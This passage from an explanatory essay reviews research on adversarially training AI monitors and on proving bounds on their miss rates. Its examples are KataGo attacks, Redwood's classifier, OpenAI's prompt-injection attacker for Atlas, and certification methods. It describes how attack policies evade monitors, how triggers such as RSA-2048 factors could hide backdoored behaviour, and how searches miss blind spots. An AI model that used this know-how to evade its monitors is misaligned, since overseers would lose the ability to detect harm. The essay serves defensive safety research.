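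More training rounds will do little to prepare a monitor for an attacker with tools or access that the training tasks lacked, because extra rounds don't expand the set of attacks those tasks allow. The malware detectors in *REPLICANT*, for example, lost most of their protection once attackers could use modifications absent from training. A developer can add tools to the training environments, but only tools that somebody has thought of.

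### KataGo and its attackers

The longest-studied case comes from the board game Go, which the open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

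Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training. They then added a fixed rule to KataGo that blocked this attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a second attacker that exploited a different weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. The second attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

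The second attacker gained its advantage from a long search against one opponent whose network it could query. It made only ordinary legal moves, and it won even though it lost to amateurs and its network was much smaller than KataGo's. A monitor may likewise have to resist attackers that are less capable than itself.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to later versions. The table gives the attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's.

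| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before adversarial training | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | Attacker with a new tactic | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
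| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

Wang and colleagues had put the first ring attacker's share at 14%, based on a lower estimate of KataGo's own training.

Later results give little support to the idea that much more adversarial training would make attacks on KataGo require too much compute, which Wang and colleagues thought plausible after the 47% result. The May 2024 version had received about 17 months of adversarial training, compared with five months for the May 2023 version. Yet the attacker that beat the May 2024 version won 75% of games instead of 47%, using only about 9% more compute in total than the May 2023 attacker. KataGo's network design had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

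### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

KataGo's developers trained it on stored positions. Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training the defender and training a new attacker for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. The defender's training data still included games from all earlier rounds, so it worked as a replay pool.

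With at least 16 visits per move, each version of the defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. The defender showed no sign of forgetting, and in most respects this is what a developer would hope for from co-training.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the ninth attacker for longer than the others. It won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although its total training took only 26% of the defender's compute. It also beat every earlier version of the defender, including three whose own attackers had done badly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those three versions had never been especially robust, and that their attackers had got stuck during training. A low miss rate at the end of a co-training round could also be the result of a stuck attacker, and the developer wouldn't know without trying a longer or different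 attack.

The final defender also faced a nearly fresh attacker, which started from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring tactic and never met the defenders from the earlier rounds. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. At 256 visits, it was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the first ring attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. The nine rounds therefore gave substantial protection against this attacker only when the defender searched deeply.

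The nearly fresh attacker also discovered a form of the ring attack. Nine rounds of training on such attacks had not taught the defender the general idea behind them, which human players pick up easily. The training had also weakened its ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 version beat the final defender in 66% of games. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

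Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different design from KataGo's, and a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The attacker had used over four times as much compute as the program, so the result shows only that the weakness isn't limited to KataGo's design. Wu and colleagues combined the two designs in a 2024 study, and Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

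KataGo's task is harder than a monitor's in some ways. It has to choose good moves for hundreds of turns, and one blunder can lose the game. A monitor only classifies what an agent has done, and it can pass doubtful cases to a person. The Go attackers could also practise against a frozen copy of KataGo as much as their compute allowed, and a monitor's developer can try to prevent that kind of practice.

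In other ways, defending a Go program is easier than monitoring. The rules are fixed, so an attacker can't acquire new kinds of move. The final score correctly labels every game, and the defender doesn't have to limit false alarms. The win rates therefore can't be used to estimate a monitor's miss rate. But a monitor could also beat every attacker it was trained against and then lose to a new one, and the Go results are good evidence that this can happen without instability or forgetting.

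### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An earlier experiment used human attackers and, as the defender, a text classifier, which is closer to a monitor. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe this project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. The team hoped to make failures so rare that the same approach might one day prevent catastrophic actions by AI systems.

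The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, then attacked it in three stages. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such passages to produce more. In the third, the contractors used an editing tool that suggested changes based on the classifier's responses, which gave them more knowledge of the classifier. People labelled every example, and after each stage the team trained a new classifier on all the data so far.

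| | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but giving contractors the tool cancelled most of that gain. A contractor with the tool could beat the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes an unaided contractor had needed against the original classifier.

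Redwood's researchers, who were more skilled attackers than the contractors, found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, partly because they looked for them in different ways. The final classifier resisted most of the passages that had beaten earlier versions. Passages that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that training had fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

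The test on ordinary text could hardly have shown an improvement, because the classifier's miss rate was already near the lowest the test could measure. With two misses in 2,447, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The classifier reached this low rate by rejecting about a quarter of harmless text. That was acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a monitor with that false-positive rate would be useless for most purposes.

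Redwood's researchers soon took a less favourable view of the project. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He said that the classifier had become somewhat more robust to the kinds of attack used in its training, but probably not much more robust to others. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a reassessment published in September 2022, the team explained that they had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short.

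### When attacker and defender both spend more

In Go and in Redwood's project, attackers became stronger in a few large steps. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) instead varied the attacker's and defender's compute gradually. They turned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. Their attacks added a short string to a text and succeeded if the classifier's answer changed from right to wrong.

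Without adversarial training, larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. In one comparison on spam, however, attacks succeeded more often against the larger model, even though it was more than 50 times the size of the smaller one. Wong and colleagues' more capable judges lost less accuracy than weaker ones, but the spam result suggests this may not hold in general.

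In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a replay pool, then trained the classifier on a mixture of the pool and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more compute in total. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

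The attacker could still recover by searching for longer. Let D be the compute spent on adversarial training and A the attack compute needed to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship in the spam task was close to a straight line, which means that

A = kD^s

where s is the slope and k depends on the model. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, to take an invented value, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much to make the attack ten times as expensive. If both sides spent 100 times as much, the attacker would have ten times what it needed for a 2% success rate, so it would succeed more often.

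Adversarial training still has some value, because A rises with D. The defender also trains only once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text. This helps the defender much more against an attacker who needs thousands of successes than against one who needs a single success.

Larger models also had a higher k, so with the same training compute, they took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. Their evidence comes from one family of models with up to about 12 billion parameters, so extending the trend to much larger monitors is speculative.

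Model size helped less when the attack changed. After training with the added string at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the string moved a little earlier, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string moved to the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Defenders also needed more compute to offset a given increase in attack compute when the attack was unfamiliar. A larger model can therefore handle a somewhat wider range of actions than its training attacker used, but these results give no reason to expect it to handle all of them.

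The strength of the training attack mattered too. Training on the strongest attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one. Training on random strings reduced the strongest attack's success against small models from over 95% to under 75%, but helped larger models much less. For a developer with a fixed budget, this favours training against a few strong attackers rather than many weak ones, provided the strong ones don't all find the same attack.

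Howe and colleagues' classifiers judged single texts, and the strongest attack used information from inside the classifier. An agent in deployment would rarely have that information, and its actions have to accomplish something harmful, while a string added to a text only has to fool the classifier. The values of s and k therefore won't apply to agent monitors. A developer can still use the same method, which is to attack a monitor with increasing amounts of compute and plot the miss rate instead of reporting it for one attacker.

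### OpenAI's hardening of ChatGPT Atlas

In 2022, Redwood's team tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a language model trained this way to harden the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas against planted instructions. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning because an attack's success may depend on a long series of actions by the agent, and the attacker gets feedback on whether the attack worked only at the end.

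OpenAI's design gives the attacker some of each kind of strength. The attacker is built from OpenAI's most capable models, so it should improve as they do. Before choosing a final attack, it can test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent and revise it several times, which lengthens the search. After each test, it also receives the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users. OpenAI plans to widen the range of attacks by adding methods that its staff see real attackers using.

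According to OpenAI, the attacker has gotten the agent to carry out harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after this training. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reported that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. OpenAI doesn't claim to have solved the problem and expects attackers to keep adapting. It says it aims to find new attacks before outsiders do and quickly defend against them. This makes attacks require more effort, but the defence still needs constant updates.

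OpenAI mainly retrains the agent, though it also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It doesn't describe training a monitor against the attacker. A monitor's developer could use the same kind of attacker but would have to reward it differently, because OpenAI's attacker succeeds when the agent obeys it. In co-training, an attack policy has to do the harm itself without being flagged.

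## What a guarantee against unseen attackers would require

OpenAI's aim of finding new attacks on its browser agent before outsiders do is a commitment to keep searching, not a guarantee. A guarantee would have to specify which attackers it covers and explain why none of them can push the monitor's miss rate above a stated limit. Claims about a finished monitor fall into four grades.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still go wrong |
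|---|---|---|
| No misses observed | One test in which no harm went unflagged | The same attacker gets through in a longer test |
| Bound for a sampled population of attackers | Many attackers, trained separately by the same procedure | The real attacker is one that this procedure rarely or never produces |
| Worst-case bound over a stated attack class | A proof, or a search known to come close to the best attack | The real attacker is outside the class |
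| Bound over all attackers | A proof that puts no limit on the attacker | The definition of harm is wrong |

An upper bound on the miss rate over all attackers is useless if harm can leave no trace in the record. If an attacker's harmful trajectories look exactly like honest work, as with the database deletions described earlier, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate misses 99% of them, so no valid bound over all attackers can be below 99%. To get a useful bound, a developer has to give the monitor a fuller record or restrict the bound to a narrower class of attacks.

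### What a test without misses proves

Suppose one attacker, no longer training, makes n independent attempts and the monitor misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.1%. This limit applies only to that attacker, on tasks like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old statistical result to tests of AI models. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would show no failures 59% of the time on a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set. If the true rate were one in 100,000, even a test of 100,000 prompts would show no failures 37% of the time.

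A monitor that misses only 0.1% of attacks can still be inadequate against an attacker that keeps trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, a developer would need the monitor to catch about 58,000 test attempts without a miss.

These figures assume that a flag doesn't stop the attacker. Suppose instead that the first flag ends the attack for good. If 0.1% of attempts do harm unflagged and the monitor flags all the others, the attacker's total chance of success stays at 0.1%, however many attempts it planned. If 90% of attempts cause no harm and raise no flag, the attacker gets about ten tries before it is stopped, and its chance rises to 1%. Responding to a flag therefore helps a great deal, provided the response also reaches other copies of the same agent.

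Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, averages over possible failure rates instead of using an upper limit. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, then after n attempts without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is 25%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 19,000 attempts without a failure, or 19 for every attempt expected in deployment.

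All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 3,000 attempts were 25 tries at each of 120 tasks, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 880 independent attempts, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.34%. The correction is approximate, but it shows why a developer should spread attempts over many tasks.

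A bound for a population of attackers requires counting attackers instead of attempts. Kaur makes a similar point about human testers: an expert who makes a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run only one trial. Suppose a developer trains 59 attackers with different random seeds, and none has a miss rate above 5%. The developer can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of attackers trained in the same way would not exceed that rate, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With only ten attackers, the guaranteed share falls from 95% to 74%. Even with 59, one attacker in twenty could be much better at evading the monitor, and someone who trains many attackers will use the best one.

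### Why a search can't certify its own result

Let V be the highest miss rate that any attacker in the class can achieve against the finished monitor, and let m be the miss rate of the best attacker that a search has found. If the search came within e of the best attack, then V ≤ m + e. For every attacker A in the class,

miss(A, M) ≤ V ≤ m + e

If m is 2% and e is 3 percentage points, no attacker in the class exceeds 5%.

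The developer can't learn e from the search. The attacker it found belongs to the class, so V is at least m. Finding a stronger attacker would only raise this lower bound, and failing to find one would leave it unchanged. The developer could find the smallest valid e only by finding V, which is the value they wanted to know.

Imagine two monitors whose miss rates against the attacker both level off at 2% during training. The best possible attack on the first succeeds 3% of the time. The second has a blind spot that training never reaches, and an attack that uses it always succeeds. The training curves could be identical, but the smallest valid e is 1 percentage point for the first monitor and 98 for the second. Something like this happened in Go, where three versions of the defender looked robust because their attackers had got stuck.

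A developer can establish an upper bound by trying every attack if the class of attacks is small enough, but an agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 50 steps already has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Mathematicians can prove how close an algorithm comes to the best answer for some simple optimisation problems, but no such proof exists for reinforcement learning on large language models. The remaining option is a proof about the monitor itself that covers a whole set of inputs at once.

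### From co-training to a guarantee

Some research on adversarial training already includes safety theorems. Liu and colleagues prove that if Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt has an average score of at least zero on a scale from −1 to 1, which they count as safe. But a defender can meet this bound and still give some unsafe responses. For example, one that scores 1 on nine responses out of ten and −1 on the tenth averages 0.8. *MAGIC* (2026) proves the stronger result that, in a game where the attacker moves first, every response the defender might give at equilibrium is safe. Both theorems assume that the scores are right and that training reached the equilibrium.

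An argument from co-training to a guarantee for a deployed monitor has five premises.

1. The harm labels are right.
2. The search came within e of the best attack in its class.
3. The real attacker belongs to that class.
4. The monitor has kept what it learned.
5. Deployment resembles training.

If all five are true, the miss rate in deployment is at most m + e, apart from sampling error.

Wrong labels can hide attacks completely. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful attacks on a model, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, pattern-matching scorers of this kind detect about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless replies as successes. If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 3% of the reported successes are real. Replacing such a scorer with a language model may not solve the problem, since *A Coin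 Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that language-model judges don't measure adversarial robustness reliably.

Attacks wrongly labeled as successful make a monitor look worse than it is. Overlooked harm matters more for a guarantee, because the developer records no miss and the attacker gets no reward for repeating the attack. If the checker overlooks half of all harm at random, the true miss rate is twice the measured one. If the checker and the monitor both overlook one kind of harm, the measured rate can be zero even though attacks that cause it always succeed. A developer can address this by limiting the guarantee to harms that a program can verify, such as a particular file leaving a sandbox. The labels are then nearly certain to be right, but the guarantee covers only those harms.

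Attackers keep getting better, so a search that finds no successful attack may reflect a weak attacker more than a strong monitor. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model that achieved what the paper calls non-trivial success rates against every model it trained against. In a test outside its training, it met all three of its goals against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. These attacks hijack agents rather than evade monitors, but they are a reason to distrust a search that finds nothing.

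A developer can test the search on monitors with known weaknesses, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose the search succeeds against 90% of weak monitors and 10% of acceptable ones. If it then fails against a new monitor, the odds that the monitor is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable monitors, a failure reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. A developer could measure actual rates by planting weaknesses in monitors, though planted weaknesses might be easier to find than natural ones. This approach can show that a large e is unlikely, but it can't set a limit on e.

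**The attack class.** Real attackers may have tools or abilities that the search never covered, and the malware detectors hardened in *REPLICANT* lost most of their protection for that reason. A developer can reduce this risk by restricting the deployed agent. If the agent can run only 20 approved commands, and the search allowed all 20, no attack can use a command outside the class. Defining the class by what the agent can do is also safer than defining it by how the attacker was trained, because nobody knows what kind of training might lead an agent to misbehave. Widening the class makes it more likely to include the real attacker, but it also makes the best attack harder to find, and so makes e harder to keep small.

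A guarantee requires the monitor to keep detecting old attacks as it learns to detect new ones. A monitor can lose this ability during training, so results from earlier rounds are weak evidence about the final version. This requirement is the easiest to meet, because the developer can freeze the monitor, test that exact version against both stored and fresh attackers, and repeat the tests after every update.

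**Deployment.** A monitor that misses no attacks in a test can still have a high miss rate on a different mix of tasks. As Kaur points out, its failures might all be on inputs that the test almost never samples but that make up nearly all of deployment. An attacker can create this mismatch deliberately by attacking only on the kinds of task where the monitor has a blind spot.

The developer could bound the miss rate separately for each kind of task and report the highest bound. At 3,000 attempts per kind, 100 kinds would take 300,000 attempts, and more would be needed to offset the greater chance of a misleading result among so many tests. Inserting attacks into real work, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's coding trajectories, would help the developer find kinds of task it had overlooked. Neither method covers work that agents will start doing only after the test.

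### What learning theory proves

Learning theory offers guarantees that cover a whole attack class, under conditions that show how much they require. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, study a classifier h that sees altered examples. For each example x with correct label y, the attacker can substitute any z from a set U(x). The robust risk is

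R(h) = average over (x, y) of [ 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise ]

An example counts as an error if even one allowed alteration fools the classifier.

The main result depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers the learner considers, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. One such class is the monitors that flag an agent when it sends more than some number of files. With one trajectory, some cut-off flags it and another doesn't. With two trajectories, no cut-off flags the one with fewer files and clears the other, so the VC dimension is 1.

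Montasser and colleagues prove that any class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the sets U(x) are. With enough examples, a suitable method almost always finds a classifier whose robust risk is close to the lowest in the class. But the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the method may have to be "improper", meaning it can return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote of many classifiers.

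The freedom to choose a classifier from outside the class is sometimes essential. For any number of training examples, the paper constructs a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that contains a perfectly robust classifier. Yet for any method that must pick a single member of the class, there is some source of examples for which, with probability at least 1/7, the method picks a classifier that an attacker can fool on more than 1/8 of examples. Retraining one monitor's weights on the attacks found so far is such a method. These failures may be unusual in practice. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that choosing from the class works under an extra condition, which it describes as likely to hold for most natural problems.

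The learner in the 2019 paper must be given U, which for an agent would mean a complete description of every possible attack. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces that description with an attacker, which brings the theory much closer to co-training. The paper first assumes a perfect attacker, which takes a classifier and an example and either returns an alteration that fools the classifier or correctly reports that none exists. One of the paper's algorithms goes through the training examples, adds each successful attack to the data, updates the classifier and starts again, until a full pass finds no successful attack. With enough examples, the resulting classifier is robust across the whole attack class.

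The proof works because a perfect attacker's failure is an upper bound: it shows that no attack exists on that example. In the notation used for the search, e is zero. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that building a perfect attacker is generally intractable. With an imperfect one, they can guarantee a low error rate only against future attacks from that same attacker, and only if it doesn't learn or adapt. In 2021, they knew of no proof that ordinary adversarial training protects even against new attacks from the method used in training.

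The paper also considers a classifier that keeps learning in deployment. Here the important quantity is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. If the right cut-off for files is one of 1,000 possible values, a learner that always tries the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. When the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of successful attacks on the best learner can't exceed this dimension, however the attacker adapts. But the paper also proves that in the worst case, an attacker can force a minimum number of successes even against a learner with unlimited ordinary data.

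For a large monitor, the limit is far too high to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the halving argument limits it to 16 billion mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the learner receives the correct label after every attack. A successful attack on a monitor goes unflagged, so the developer may never learn that it happened.

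### Certificates for small changes

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a typical method, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. If the vote is decisive enough, changing up to a certain number of tokens can't reverse it. Unlike a failed search for attacks, this covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has tried.

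However, the class is small. A certificate of this kind might prove that a monitor that flags one trajectory also flags every version with up to ten changed tokens. But an attack policy writes a new trajectory rather than editing a flagged one. The new trajectory may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the tools return different results whenever the policy acts differently. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of harm. Changing one character in a file path can make a routine clean-up delete a database, and rewriting every comment in a program may not affect how harmful it is.

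Guarantees also weaken as interactions get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) certifies conversations in which an attacker can make small edits to each message, typically five characters. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with probability p at each turn, the simplest bound for k turns is pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this gives 60% for ten turns and 8% for 50. An agent working for 200 steps would need a probability of 99.95% at each step for an overall bound of 90%.

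Liu, Chong and colleagues prove that this exponential decline can't be avoided without further assumptions about the conversation. They then look for assumptions that help, such as that conversations stay mostly within a few safe kinds of state and rarely move between them. In their example of 20 turns, this raises the bound from 12% to 24%. Another assumption is "persistence", which requires a model to stay safe, and keep most of its margin of safety, with probability at least β at every turn. They say that this improves the bound to βᵏ when β is greater than p. But by their definitions, a model that meets this requirement already stays safe with probability at least β, so β can't be greater than p. They also estimate these quantities by sampling, which weakens their claim of a worst-case guarantee.

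*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka et al., 2026) describes a test that uses a classifier's internal vectors instead of counting edits. Kezins and colleagues draw boxes around the vectors that a classifier computes for 10,000 toxic texts, then calculate the lowest score that any point in a box could get. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. They tested three classifiers, with one box or several and at two thresholds, and none passed. This doesn't prove that any harmful text evades the classifiers, because a low-scoring point may not correspond to any text, and the researchers couldn't convert the points back into words.

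Even if the largest classifier, which has 8 billion parameters, had passed, the guarantee would have covered little, because a single box built from its known toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones. A probabilistic version of the method covered more, between 55% and 90% at the standard threshold. But it assumes that harmful texts follow a fitted statistical distribution, and an attacker would look for texts that don't.

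### Conditions that a search can't construct

Even a very thorough search cannot find some failures. Hubinger's example, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, and finding them is far beyond known methods, but anyone who had them could check them with one multiplication. A model could behave well until the primes appear in its input, and then cause harm. No attacker in training could produce that input, although someone may publish the primes years later. The same problem arises for any condition that is easier to recognise than to create.

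Co-training handles one form of this problem well. If a working agent would attack only after seeing the primes, the developer doesn't need to trigger it, because the monitor learns from the trajectories of an attack policy that attacks without a trigger. Success depends on whether the agent's attack, once triggered, resembles those the monitor has seen.

A hidden condition in the monitor is much harder to deal with. The monitor might let through any trajectory that contains the two primes, either because someone tampered with its training data or because it has aims of its own. The search could then give a miss rate of 0.1% when the worst case is 100%, and no amount of further training would show the difference.

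Christiano's proposed answer, which Hubinger develops, is relaxed adversarial training. The adversary no longer has to produce an input that makes the model fail. It only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, which might be a person helped by copies of the model, then estimates two probabilities. The penalty in training is

the highest value, over all descriptions d, of P(d occurs in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given d)

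If a described situation has a 1% chance of occurring and the model would fail in it 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. A model can therefore be penalized for a failure that nobody can demonstrate. Multiplying by the chance that the situation occurs keeps far-fetched situations from dominating the penalty.

The overseer still needs a reliable way to estimate the second probability. It can't run the model on an input that nobody can construct, so it has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger calls this transparency and considers it the core problem. There must be a model that is good at its job, easy enough to find by training, and open enough to inspection for the overseer to become confident that it is safe. He writes that the approach seems to have little chance of working if no method can provide this.

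A monitor may be an easier case than the general-purpose models Hubinger had in mind, because it has a narrow task and can be much smaller than the agent it watches. Existing methods are still far from what he describes. Kezins and colleagues' exact calculations cover only the last step of a classifier, while the overseer would need to understand the whole network. Without methods that can do this, a developer has to rely on the monitor's origins, which is one reason to build it from a smaller, better-trusted model.
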